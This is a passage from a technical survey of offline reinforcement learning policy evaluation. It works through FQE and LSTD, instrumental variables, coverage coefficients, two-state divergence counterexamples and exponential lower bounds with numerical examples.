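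Antos and colleagues proposed in 2008 to estimate the unwanted variance and subtract it. For each candidate f, their method fits another function g to the labels r + γf(s′, π) by ordinary regression. The squared error that remains after the best fit is the noise in the labels, and subtracting it from the loss of f leaves the squared Bellman error. This works only if g's class also contains the backup of every candidate f. If f and g share the same class, that requirement is Bellman completeness. If g has a separate class, enlarging it can only make the requirement easier to meet. However, a larger class needs more data, and using a separate class makes the optimization problem harder, since f is chosen to minimize a quantity that g is chosen to maximize.

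FQE, with its frozen labels, needs neither repair, but its repeated regressions can diverge.

### The instrumental variable in LSTD

LSTD handles the noise in a different way, which econometricians would recognize. If the true value function is linear with weights θ*, rearranging the Bellman equation gives

r(s, a) = (φ(s, a) − γE[φ(s′, a′)])ᵀθ*

This has the form of a regression problem, with the reward as the label and the expression in brackets as the input. The expected next features in that expression are unknown, and each record provides only X = φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′), which is the correct input plus noise. Unlike label noise, which averages out, input noise biases the regression weights no matter how much data there is.

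Consider a state that pays 1, after which the process either ends or moves, with equal chance, to a bonus state that pays 20 and ends. At γ = 0.9 the value of the initial state is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The single feature is 1 in the initial state, 2 in the bonus state and 0 after the end, so θ* = 10 gives the correct value everywhere. Every record starts in the initial state. X is then 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 or 1 − 0 = 1, with an average of 0.1. Regressing the reward on X gives

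θ = E[Xr]/E[X²] = 0.1/0.82 ≈ 0.12

when the correct answer is 10.

An instrumental variable is correlated with the true input but not with the noise in it. Amortila and colleagues treat the current features φ(s, a) as the instrument in LSTD. For a given state and action, the noise in the next features averages to zero, so it still averages to zero when multiplied by φ(s, a). Multiplying both sides of the reward equation by φ(s, a) and averaging over the data gives E[φ(s, a)Xᵀ]θ = E[φ(s, a)r], which is the LSTD equation Aθ = b. In the example, φ is 1 in every record, so LSTD divides the average reward by the average of X and gets 1/0.1 = 10. At γ = 0, the input and the instrument are the same.

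Uehara and colleagues point out that the Bellman equation differs from the usual instrumental-variable problem in that the unknown function appears on both sides, evaluated at different points. This lets FQE hold one side fixed and regress on the other, an approach they had not seen anyone apply to standard instrumental-variable problems.

Removing the bias can leave a lot of variance. In the example, the standard deviation of X is 0.9, nine times its average. With 10,000 records, the LSTD estimate has a standard error of about 9% of the true value. With 100 records, the average of X is negative about 14% of the time, and LSTD then assigns a negative value to a state from which every reward is positive. The biased regression would have given far more stable estimates, but they would always have been wrong.

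### Feature-dynamics coverage

Earlier analyses of LSTD under realizability alone often expressed the coverage it needs through the smallest singular value of A, which measures how close A is to having no inverse. Amortila and colleagues object that this value changes when the features are rescaled and does not depend on where the process starts. The stay-or-go log illustrates the second objection. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, the row of A for s₁ has length 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001 under either policy. The inverse of the smallest singular value is therefore at least 1,000 for both, even though "always stay" never reaches s₁.

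Their replacement is

C_φ = (1−γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀

which they call feature-dynamics coverage. As before, φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimated policy value is at most a constant times

(V_max/(1−γ)) · √(C_φ log(1/δ)/n)

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/√n. The bound applies once n passes a threshold. Both the threshold and the extra terms may still depend on the number of features and on how close A is to singular. A companion bound has neither, but it uses the sample versions of A and Σ and replaces log(1/δ) with d + log(1/δ).

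As in the bandit case, LSTD's estimate is a weighted average of the observed rewards. Record i has weight φ₀ᵀA⁻¹φ(sᵢ, aᵢ), with A in place of Σ, and C_φ is the average squared weight times (1−γ)². For "always go" at γ = 0.9, a record of "go" in s₀ has a weight of about 2. A record from s₁ has a weight of 900, so a little noise in those few records is enough to ruin the estimate.

Another interpretation explains the name. Let B^π be the transpose of Σ⁻¹Σ_cr. Multiplying the current features by B^π gives the best linear prediction of the next features under the target policy. Starting from φ₀ and applying B^π repeatedly produces a sequence of predicted feature vectors:

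φ₀, B^πφ₀, (B^π)²φ₀, …

Give step t the weight (1−γ)γ^t and add them up. Amortila and colleagues prove that if the result is μ_φ, then

C_φ = μ_φᵀΣ⁻¹μ_φ

provided that the sum converges, which it does when every eigenvalue of B^π is smaller than 1/γ in absolute value. The coefficient thus measures how well the data cover the features that the target policy would meet if features really evolved according to B^π.

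The true average features may not evolve that way. In the bonus example, all records start with a feature of 1, and the average next feature is also 1, so B^π = 1. The predicted feature is therefore 1 at every step, as if the process stayed in the initial state and collected a reward of 1 each time. The true average feature is 1 for the first two steps and 0 from then on. Both sequences have a discounted total reward of 10, because realizability makes their values equal. But the coverage that matters for LSTD is that of the predicted sequence, which has a C_φ of 1. The same calculation with the true features gives 0.19² ≈ 0.04.

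In several familiar cases the definition reduces to a simpler one:

- At γ = 0 only φ₀ remains in the sequence, and C_φ is the square of ‖φ₀‖_Σ⁻¹, the norm in the regression bound for bandits.
- With one indicator feature per state-action pair, B^π is the transpose of P^π and μ_φ is the true occupancy μ^π. C_φ is then Σ μ^π²/μ^D, which is 2.02 for "always stay" and 81.02 for "always go".
- When an analyst sorts states into groups, as Lee and colleagues did with their 60 patient types, and the policy depends only on the group, B^π describes a simplified process that moves between groups. C_φ is the coverage coefficient in that process. Its transition probabilities average over the patients in the data, who may differ from those the target policy would produce within the same group.
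- Under Bellman completeness the linear prediction of the next features is exact. The imaginary process and the real one then have the same average features, and it is enough for the data to cover the average feature vector under μ^π.

Earlier analyses of grouped states measured coverage in the simplified process, while most work on linear features measured it in the real one. Amortila and colleagues show that the two measures agree under completeness and that, without it, their bound for LSTD depends on coverage in the simplified process. Completeness also keeps the eigenvalues of B^π from exceeding 1 in magnitude. Under realizability alone they can exceed 1, so the predicted features can grow without limit even though the real ones are bounded.

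### Polynomial rates for small state spaces

None of this makes long horizons hopeless when there are few enough states to store the values in a table. Chen and colleagues analyze the most direct method, which estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then solves the Bellman equation as if the estimates were correct. They assume known rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can draw next states from any of the S states on request. To estimate the policy's value within a tolerance of e in every state, it is enough to draw a total of about

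S / ((1−γ)³e²)

samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The result holds for every tolerance up to the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ).

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by 1,000 for a fixed tolerance, but only by 10 if the tolerance is a fixed percentage of the largest possible value. The number also grows more slowly with S than one might expect. A table of transition probabilities has about S² entries, so with a short horizon and a moderate tolerance there are too few samples to learn it accurately. The value estimate can still be accurate because it depends only on certain averages of the entries.

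The proof uses a version of the error identity in which the Bellman error comes from errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Assuming the worst case at every step and multiplying by 1/(1−γ) gives a fourth power of the horizon. The sharper argument gives a third power because the next state's value cannot be highly uncertain at every step of a path. Without discounting, the variances of the successive steps add up to no more than the variance of the total reward, and the total reward is bounded. At γ = 0.99, the improvement is a factor of 100.

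No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Chen and colleagues explain why with a two-state process. The first state gives a reward of 1 at each step and continues with probability p. Otherwise the process moves to the second state, where the reward is 0 forever. The value of the first state is therefore 1/(1−γp). For γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.3, they compare p ≈ 0.963 with p ≈ 0.976. The values are 7.5 and about 8.2, too far apart for any one estimate to be within 0.3 of both. Telling the two processes apart requires detecting a difference of 0.013 in the probability of leaving the first state, which rarely happens. With 33 samples or fewer per state, every estimator misses the tolerance on at least one of the processes with probability above 10%.

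The same construction produces the cubed factor of 1/(1−γ). A gap of e in value corresponds to a gap of about (1−γ)²e in p. Departures happen with probability of about 1−γ, so their variance is also about 1−γ. The number of samples needed to detect the gap is roughly the variance divided by the squared gap, or (1−γ)/((1−γ)⁴e²), which equals 1/((1−γ)³e²).

A simulator provides good coverage by design. If each of the three state-action pairs in the stay-or-go log made up a third of the records, the coverage coefficient at γ = 0.9 would be 3 for "always stay" and 2.46 for "always go". With logged data, coverage enters the rate explicitly. Yin and colleagues consider problems that end after H steps, with finite sets of states and actions. They give the mean squared error of FQE, and of the counting method, as about

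H²τ_sτ_a/n

for n trajectories. Here τ_s is the largest ratio between the target policy's chance of being in a state at a given step and the behavior policy's chance, and τ_a is the corresponding ratio for choosing an action. The leading term of the error matches the Cramér–Rao lower bound, a classical limit on the variance of unbiased estimators.

The error of importance sampling over whole trajectories grows exponentially in H. In the coin-toss example, τ_a stays at 2 as H increases from 8 days to 30. H² grows by a factor of about 14, while the largest importance weight grows from 256 to about a billion.

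The rate is polynomial in the horizon only if τ_s stays moderate, and using a table does not guarantee that. If the state includes the number of consecutive days on the drug, the coin-tossing clinicians produce an unbroken run of t days with probability 1/2^t, while the target policy always does. The ratio τ_s then doubles every day, and the exponential growth returns. The bound is also proportional to the number of states S, so it gives no useful guarantee for the uncompressed hospital records, which have more than 10⁷³ possible states.

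## Two-state examples: a diverging algorithm and an unsolvable problem

With a full table of values, the error in the previous section grew only polynomially with the horizon. Those results depend on P^π being a table of probabilities, which averages predictions over next states, so the error in the average can't exceed the largest error in those predictions. In a linear class, the smaller matrix Σ⁻¹Σ_cr replaces P^π and can enlarge errors. Two problems, each with two states, one feature and no actions to choose, show the consequences. In the first, FQE diverges even though the data cover both states and the class contains the true values. In the second, no algorithm can find the true value, even from infinitely many records.

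### FQE with a single weight

The first problem is the two-state example of Perdomo and colleagues from the opening section. As a reminder, s₀ leads to s₁, which loops, the feature is 1 in s₀ and 2 in s₁, and the rewards of +1 and −1 average out to zero, so the true weight is zero. Suppose that 90% of the records start in s₀ and 10% in s₁, and that γ is 0.9. Then

Σ = 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 2² = 1.3

Σ_cr = 0.9 × (1 × 2) + 0.1 × (2 × 2) = 2.2

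Each round of FQE solves Σθₖ = b + γΣ_crθₖ₋₁. With unlimited data b is zero, because the expected reward is zero, and therefore

θₖ = (0.9 × 2.2/1.3) θₖ₋₁ ≈ 1.52 θₖ₋₁

All of θ is error, and every round makes it about 52% larger.

Suppose the current weight is 1. Both states lead to s₁, where the prediction is 2, so every record gets the label 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This label is above the current prediction for s₀ and below the one for s₁, but both predictions depend on the same weight, so the fit cannot raise one and lower the other. Records from s₀ are nine times as common, so the best fit raises the weight to 1.52. The prediction for s₁ is then 3.05, the next labels are 2.74, and the next fit increases the weight by the same factor.

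With unlimited data, FQE would stay at the correct weight of zero if it started there. In a finite sample, it soon moves away because the rewards don't average exactly to zero. With 10,000 records, the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.009 after one round. The standard deviation grows to 1.1 after ten rounds and 76 after twenty. By then the prediction for s₁ is typically off by about 150, in a problem where no value can exceed 10. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which uses the same transitions with a discount of 0.99, calls the true weight a "repelling equilibrium".

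Missing data cannot explain this. A process that starts in s₀ spends 90% of its discounted time in s₁, which has 10% of the records, so concentrability is only 9. The trouble comes from the mix of records. If a share p of them starts in s₀, the multiplier is

γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p)

At γ = 0.9, this is below 1 only if p is less than a third, and at γ = 0.99, only if p is less than about 4%. A log that matches the discounted occupancy of the process has p = 1 − γ, which keeps this quantity below 1 at every discount.

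Perdomo and colleagues note that FQE fails here because it is sensitive to the scale of the next state's features, and that it would converge if the feature in s₁ were smaller than 1. An analyst can't always make that change. If the expected reward were −0.8 in s₀ and 0.2 in s₁, the true values would be 1 and 2, and a single feature could represent them only if its value in s₁ were twice its value in s₀.

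Lowering the discount helps. With 90% of the records in s₀, the multiplier is below 1 only when γ is below 1.3/2.2, or about 0.59. At γ = 0 the multiplier is zero, so the first regression gives the final estimate.

### LSTD on the same data

LSTD solves Aθ = b directly, with

A = Σ − γΣ_cr = 1.3 − 1.98 = −0.68

The version with expected rewards of −0.8 and 0.2 is a better test because its true weight is 1 instead of 0. Here b = 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 2 × 0.2 = −0.68, so LSTD returns −0.68/−0.68 = 1. Starting from zero on the same data, FQE gives −0.52 after one round and −1.32 after two, and continues toward minus infinity.

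If x is the multiplier, FQE computes b/Σ times the geometric series 1 + x + x² + …, adding one term per round, while LSTD computes b/Σ times the formula for the sum of that series, 1/(1 − x). When x is between −1 and 1, FQE converges to the LSTD result. At x = 1.52 the series diverges, but the formula gives −1.91, and multiplying this by b/Σ = −0.52 gives the correct weight of 1.

For the original problem with zero expected reward and 90% of the records in s₀, the discount affects the two algorithms as follows:

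| Discount γ | FQE multiplier | A | Standard error of LSTD's weight, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.057 |
| 13/22 ≈ 0.59 | 1 | 0 | no reliable estimate |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | −0.68 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | 1.68 | −0.88 | 0.013 |

Perdomo and colleagues write that LSTD's matrix is invertible in this example for every γ and every p strictly between 0 and 1. The arithmetic gives one exception for each p. Since A is 4 − 3p − γ(4 − 2p), it is zero at

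γ = (4 − 3p)/(4 − 2p)

For p = 0.9 that is 13/22, exactly where FQE stops converging. The slip doesn't affect their argument, because at γ = 0.9 FQE diverges and LSTD works. But LSTD does poorly at some discounts in the middle of the range, and in this example it is more accurate at a discount of 0.99 than at 0.5.

A natural fix for FQE is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. According to Perdomo and colleagues, a penalty that shrinks as the data grow does not stop the divergence, while a fixed penalty introduces a bias that later rounds amplify. In the rewarded version, adding a penalty of 1 to Σ lowers the multiplier to 1.98/2.3, or 0.86, so FQE converges, but to −2.1 when the true weight is 1. Any penalty large enough to stop the divergence here produces a weight with the wrong sign.

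### Earlier divergence results

The example comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996). *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* used the same two states and features, with equal weight on each state. The multiplier is then 1.2γ, and repeated least-squares fitting diverges whenever γ is above 5/6. At the time, the field had striking successes, above all Tesauro's backgammon program, but few proofs. Bertsekas, in *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, had given an example in which a method that mixes observed returns with bootstrapping gets worse as the share of bootstrapping rises. That method still converges, though to a poor approximation. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that least-squares fitting can diverge even when the class contains a perfect answer.

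To avoid divergence, they also proposed sorting states into groups and storing one value per group, much as Lee and colleagues did with their 60 patient types. Each fitted value is then an average of labels, and the method converges however the records are spread over the states. The resulting values can still be inaccurate, with a worst-case error equal to the largest spread of true values within any group, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). Tsitsiklis and Van Roy tested the method on Tetris with a discount of 0.9999, which makes that factor 10,000.

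Baird had published another example in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a star with five outer states that all lead to an inner one under the target policy. The data include all six states equally often, so the inner state gets one update in six even though the target policy always goes there. Under Q-learning, a bootstrapping method for finding the best policy, the weights grow without bound.

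These failures come from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto later named the "deadly triad". *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule of thumb that any two are fine but all three together can be unstable. The two-state example fits this rule. With a separate table entry for each state, errors shrink by a factor of γ per round. Training on full observed returns instead of bootstrapping would make the problem an ordinary regression. If the records came from the long-run behavior of the process, they would all be in s₁ and the multiplier would again be γ.

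"Off-policy" has a narrow meaning in this example because there are no actions, so the two policies can't choose differently. The slides divide off-policy learning into two problems. The problem about the future is how to build correct targets, which has a known solution. The problem about the present is which states the algorithm updates and how often. The two-state example contains only this second problem.

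Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, had reached the same diagnosis for the early counterexamples, following a suggestion by Sutton. All of them sampled states at frequencies unrelated to the dynamics of the process. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning with linear features converges when states are sampled as the process visits them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses this to explain Tesauro's success. His backgammon program combined bootstrapping with function approximation, but it learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating.

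Temporal-difference learning (TD) is an incremental version of FQE. After each record, it adjusts the weights slightly to move the prediction toward the label, then recomputes the labels. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) compares the two by the number of updates they make toward each set of labels. TD makes one, and FQE in effect makes infinitely many. Other methods, such as deep Q-networks that use a frozen copy of the network to supply the labels, make a fixed number in between.

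Neither FQE nor TD is always the more stable, although FQE has that reputation. In the example above, with 90% of the records in s₀, both diverge above the same discount. TD diverges there because its average update is a small multiple of b − Aθ, which moves the weight away from the solution when A is negative. If the feature in s₁ is instead −2 and 95% of the records are in s₀, the FQE multiplier at γ = 0.9 is −1.33, so the weight flips sign and grows every round. But A is +2.68, so TD converges if its steps are small enough. LSTD works in both cases.

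*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) summarizes other ways to stop the divergence, each of which has a drawback. Baird's own proposal is slow and runs into the double-sampling problem. LSTD is stable, but the work per step grows with the square of the number of weights. Gradient TD methods, developed from 2008 on, avoid both double sampling and this quadratic growth, but they need a second set of weights with its own step size. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that gradient TD methods converge to the fixed point of the projected Bellman equation, the equation that LSTD solves.

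### Stability and invertibility

With d features, the multiplier becomes the matrix γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr, and its spectral radius decides whether FQE converges. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. Perdomo and colleagues call a problem stable if Σ is invertible and the spectral radius of γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr is below 1. For realizable and stable problems, they prove that FQE's average error over the data distribution is, with probability at least 1 − δ and for large enough n, at most about

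cond(P) · ‖P‖² · √(d log(1/δ)/n)

plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The matrix P measures how much the rounds amplify errors in total. It is

P = I + MᵀM + (M²)ᵀM² + …

where M is the matrix γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr after a change of coordinates that turns Σ into the identity. ‖P‖ is the largest eigenvalue of P, and cond(P) is the ratio of its largest to its smallest. With one feature and multiplier x, P is simply 1/(1 − x²).

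When the spectral radius is above 1, the variance of FQE's weights grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the algorithm knows Σ and Σ_cr exactly and that only the rewards are noisy, so better knowledge of the transitions would not prevent this growth.

LSTD needs only that Σ and I − γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr are invertible, which is the same as requiring that Σ and A are. Its error bound is

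(1/σ²) · √(d log(1/δ)/n)

up to constants, with σ the smallest singular value of I − M. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, σ is 0.52. Every stable problem is also invertible, because 1 can't be an eigenvalue of a matrix whose eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in size. LSTD therefore succeeds wherever FQE does, and the two-state example proves that the reverse is false.

Both bounds can be far better than the effective horizon suggests. Suppose a patient stays in the hospital each day with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves for a state with no further reward and a feature of 0. The feature is 1 in the hospital, where all the records come from. The multiplier is 0.7γ, so ‖P‖ never exceeds 2 and σ never falls below 0.3, even at a discount of 0.9999. The effective horizon is then 10,000 days, but the value depends on how long the reward lasts, which here is a few days.

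Stability is a statement about the long run, and individual rounds can still make things much worse. Perdomo and colleagues construct a problem with two features in which

γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr = γ × [0, 1/ε; ε, 0]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, one round can multiply an error by 90, but two rounds multiply every error by exactly 0.81. The problem is therefore stable, and FQE converges in the limit, though ‖P‖ is in the tens of thousands and the bound requires an enormous dataset.

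When Σ is invertible, Bellman completeness and low distribution shift (both discussed in a later section) each imply stability, so stability covers the cases in which earlier work had proved that FQE succeeds. Perdomo and colleagues also show that the value function need not be exactly linear. If some linear function is within a small distance of it everywhere, the extra error is proportional to that distance, with a factor that includes 1/σ.

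### A lower bound for linear estimators

FQE and LSTD use the data only through Σ, Σ_cr and b, which are averages of products of two quantities (low-order moments). Perdomo and colleagues prove that when Σ is invertible but A is singular, no method that uses only these averages can be right in general, even with infinite data. For every such problem, there is a second one with the same states, transitions, features and averages but a different value function. A method that uses only the averages returns the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

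To construct the second problem, take a nonzero weight vector v with Av = 0 and add to each reward a small multiple of

(γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a))ᵀv

This adds the same multiple of −Av to b, which leaves b unchanged because Av = 0, but it does change the values. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving −φ(s, a)ᵀv for the starting state and action. The new value function is therefore still linear in the features, with different weights.

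The exceptional discount of the first example makes this concrete. At γ = 13/22, taking v = 1 adds 2/11 to every reward in s₀ and subtracts 9/11 from every reward in s₁. The true values change from 0 and 0 to −1 and −2. But b is

0.9 × 2/11 − 0.1 × 2 × 9/11 = 0

just as before. FQE and LSTD cannot distinguish the two problems. An analyst who averaged the rewards of each state separately would find 0.18 and −0.82 instead of zeros and could compute the right values at once.

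So the theorem limits only one family of methods. That family is also slightly narrower than the paper's definition, which lets an estimator use the plain average reward, because in the example that average is 0 in one problem and about 0.08 in the other. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar case at other discounts, with data from both states, and note that a simple table solves it too.

### Data from only one of two states

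No algorithm can solve the second example. In *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) keep the same transitions but change the features to γ in s₀ and 1 in s₁. The reward is 0 in s₀ and an unknown constant r in s₁. Every logged transition goes from s₀ to s₁ with reward 0.

Realizability holds for every r. The value of s₁ is r/(1−γ), and the value of s₀ is γ times that, because s₀ gives no reward and leads to s₁ in one step. The features have the same ratio, so the weight θ* = r/(1−γ) gives both values exactly.

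Feature coverage also holds. The usual form of the assumption limits feature vectors to length 1, so Σ can be at most 1. Here Σ is γ², which is 0.81 at γ = 0.9.

The remaining averages are Σ_cr = γ × 1 = γ and b = γ × 0 = 0. Therefore

A = γ² − γ × γ = 0

and LSTD's equation reads 0 × θ = 0, which every weight satisfies. In FQE the multiplier is exactly 1, so each round returns the weight it started from. The Bellman error in s₀ is zero for every θ, since the prediction γθ always equals the discounted prediction for s₁. A perfect fit to the log is therefore no evidence that the weight is right.

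No other algorithm can do better, because r never appears in the data. If r is 0 in one version of the problem and 1 in another, then at γ = 0.9 the value of s₀ is 0 in the first and 9 in the second. The two versions produce identical logs of any length, so any estimate is wrong by at least 4.5 in one of them. The rare-drug bandit in the opening section was also hard because two versions looked alike, but 3,000 records were usually enough to tell them apart.

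Amortila and colleagues extend the construction in two ways. For d features, they use d separate copies of the two states and spread the data evenly over the first state of each copy. Every eigenvalue of Σ is then γ²/d, close to the best possible value of 1/d. To show that choosing the better policy is also impossible, they add a second action in s₀ that leads to a third state with its own unknown reward. The learner is like a hospital that tries two treatments, sends each group of patients to a different clinic, and never learns what happens there. However many patients receive each treatment, the hospital can't tell from its records which treatment is better.

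A smaller discount weakens the example in two ways at once. With rewards between 0 and 1, the unavoidable error at s₀ is γ/(2(1−γ)), half the distance between the two possible values:

| Discount γ | Feature coverage Σ | Unavoidable error at s₀ | As a share of the largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.5 | 45% |
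| 0.99 | 0.98 | 49.5 | 49.5% |

At γ = 0, the feature and the value of s₀ are both zero, so that value is known without any data. For small positive discounts, the coverage assumption starts to fail. Dividing both features by γ would restore Σ to 1, but the feature in s₁ would then be 1/γ, which exceeds the length limit. As the horizon grows, coverage approaches its maximum, but the value becomes almost completely unknown.

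*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) uses a related construction to prove a lower bound that ranges from exponential to infinite, depending on how strong the required feature coverage is. The construction exists only if dγ² is greater than 1, where d is the number of features and γ is the discount. With ten features, the discount must be above about 0.32.

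### The dispute over feature coverage

One could object that the second example is unfair, because the target policy spends 90% of its discounted time in a state that the log omits, which leaves its value unknown. The problem would then be the assumption, under which such a log counts as well covered. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) cite the two-state example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* and conclude that feature coverage "may not be the right assumption for offline RL".

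The problem does become solvable once any records start in s₁. If their share is q > 0, then A becomes q(1−γ), which is positive, and LSTD gives the average reward observed in s₁ divided by 1−γ. Suppose rewards in s₁ have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and q is 1%. Then 10,000 records include 100 rewards from s₁, and their average has a standard error of about 0.1. At γ = 0.9 the weight has a standard error of about 1, which is imprecise but will shrink with more data.

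But the same gap in the data would do no harm in a bandit, just as the painkiller records were enough to evaluate a pill that nobody had taken. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) make the same point about problems with a horizon of one step in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* A bandit comparable to the two-state example has two contexts, with features 0.9 and 1 and expected rewards 0.9θ* and θ*. All the records come from the first context, so Σ is 0.81, as before. With 10,000 records and a noise standard deviation of 1, regression estimates θ*, which is also the expected reward in the unobserved context, with a standard error of 0.011.

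The two problems have the same features, coverage and missing state, but different labels. In the bandit, the average label is 0.9 times the true weight, so each record carries information about that weight. In the longer problem, the label is 0.9 times the current guess, so a record from s₀ is consistent with any guess. Feature coverage is a reasonable assumption in ordinary regression, which extrapolates from labels that are right on average. Bootstrapped labels are right on average only if the prediction at the next state is already right, and feature coverage doesn't ensure that.

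The objection still limits what the example proves. An analyst could treat infinite concentrability as a warning, and requiring the data to include every state that the target policy visits would rule out the example. A later section addresses the separate question of whether this stronger coverage makes realizability sufficient.

The example also depends on the infinite horizon. It simplifies a result by Wang, Foster and Kakade for problems that end after H steps, where the number of samples needed is exponential in H but finite. Researchers usually expect results to carry over between the two settings, with H corresponding to 1/(1−γ). Amortila and colleagues believe the finite-horizon construction cannot be shortened in the same way, because it has to start from a negligible error and enlarge it at every step. They leave open whether the two lower bounds are essentially the same.

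## A chain of states that needs exponentially many samples

The two-state problem simplifies an earlier one, whose data do contain the necessary information, but so faintly that recovering it takes a number of records exponential in the horizon. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade consider problems that end after H steps, without discounting. They grant the learner two generous assumptions:

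- The value function of every policy, including the target policy, is linear in d known features, with separate weights for each step.
- At every step the data cover all feature directions equally, so each eigenvalue of Σ is 1/d, the best possible value for feature vectors of length at most 1.

They prove that, for any algorithm, there is a problem of this kind on which it needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value within a constant error with probability 0.9.

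### Building the chain

The chain has H levels, one for each step. Each level has m = d/2 numbered ordinary states and one special state. There are two actions. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next level's special state, and the second leads to the next level's ordinary state with the same number. In a special state, both actions lead to the next level's special state. The process starts in the special state of level 1, so it visits only special states under any policy.

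With d = 10 and H = 10, each level has five ordinary states and one special state. That makes 60 states and 120 state-action pairs, the same size as the diuretic model.

Each combination of an ordinary state and an action has its own indicator feature. The first m features belong to the first action and the other m to the second. The special state has the same feature vector for both actions, with 1/√m in each of the first m places and zeros elsewhere, so this vector also has length 1. It combines known features in equal amounts, like the pill that combined two painkillers.

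Ordinary states pay nothing until the last level, where each pays +1 with probability (1 + r₀)/2 and −1 otherwise. Their average reward is therefore r₀, a small number that the learner does not know. Special states pay fixed rewards that also depend on r₀. The reward is √m · r₀ at the last level, and at an earlier level h it is

r₀(√m − 1) · m^((H−h)/2)

The records at each level divide evenly among the ordinary states and the two actions, which gives Σ = I/d. No record starts in a special state, but half the records above the last level end in one.

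### Checking that the values are linear

The rewards in the special states keep the values linear. At the last level, an ordinary state has value r₀, so the first m weights are all r₀. The linear prediction for the special state is then m · r₀/√m = √m · r₀, which matches its reward.

One level up, the first action in an ordinary state gives no reward and leads to that special state, so the action's value is √m · r₀. Linearity requires the value of the special state on this level to be √m times as large, or m · r₀. The next special state contributes √m · r₀ of this, and the reward formula gives the remaining r₀(√m − 1)√m.

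The same step repeats at every level, and each repetition multiplies the special state's value by √m. At the start of the chain its value is

r₀ · m^(H/2)

Only the second action in an ordinary state has a value that depends on the policy, because it leads to another ordinary state where the policy has a real choice. Each of these state-action pairs has its own feature, so a linear function can match any value. The class is therefore realizable for every policy, but it is not Bellman complete, as a later section explains.

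### Telling a fair coin from a biased one

In one version of the problem, r₀ and the starting value are both 0. In the other, r₀ is m^(−H/2) and the starting value is 1. An estimate that is always less than 1/2 away from the true starting value would be enough to tell the versions apart. Both versions have the same features and transitions, and all rewards in the data above the last level are zero. The only evidence is in the last level's coin flips, which are fair in the first version and slightly biased in the second.

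With d = 10 and H = 10, the average reward to detect is 5⁻⁵ = 0.00032, so the coin comes up +1 with probability 0.50016. The average of n flips has a standard error of about 1/√n, so reducing the standard error to 0.00032 takes 5¹⁰ flips, or about 9.8 million. A test that is right 90% of the time in both versions needs about 64 million. With a million flips, the best possible test is right only 56% of the time. Doubling the horizon to 20 raises 5^H to about 95 trillion.

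A single record from the first special state would be enough to distinguish the two versions, because the reward there is 0 in one and 0.55 in the other. More than half of the policy's total reward comes from that first step. The log has no record of it, so the learner can infer that reward only from the coin flips, through nine levels of linear relationships.

Choosing a good policy is just as hard. Wang, Foster and Kakade add an initial choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the chain. The right choice depends on whether the chain is worth 0 or 1.

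### Fitted Q-evaluation, level by level

When a problem ends after H steps, FQE takes only one pass, from the last level back to the first, and fits a separate set of weights at each level. The paper calls this least-squares policy evaluation. Suppose each level of the ten-level chain has a million records, so each ordinary state-action pair has 100,000.

At level 10 the labels are coin flips. Each weight is an average of 100,000 flips and has a standard error of 0.0032. The prediction for the special state is the sum of the first five weights divided by √5. The weights' errors are independent and partly cancel, so the prediction also has a standard error of 0.0032.

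At level 9, every record of the first action gets this one prediction as its label. The first five weights therefore have the same error, and nothing cancels. Adding five equal errors and dividing by √5 multiplies the error by √5, or about 2.24. The result becomes the label at level 8, and so on up the chain:

| Level | Value of the special state when r₀ = 0.00032 | Standard error of FQE's prediction |
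|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.0032 |
| 9 | 0.0016 | 0.0071 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |

FQE is unbiased here, since its estimates would average to the right value over many datasets. But a standard error of 4.4 is too large to tell 0 from 1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about two billion records per level.

The value and the error grow at the same rate, so the relative error is as large at level 10 as at level 1. An analyst who looked only at level 10 would see an absolute error of 0.003 and probably think the fit was excellent.

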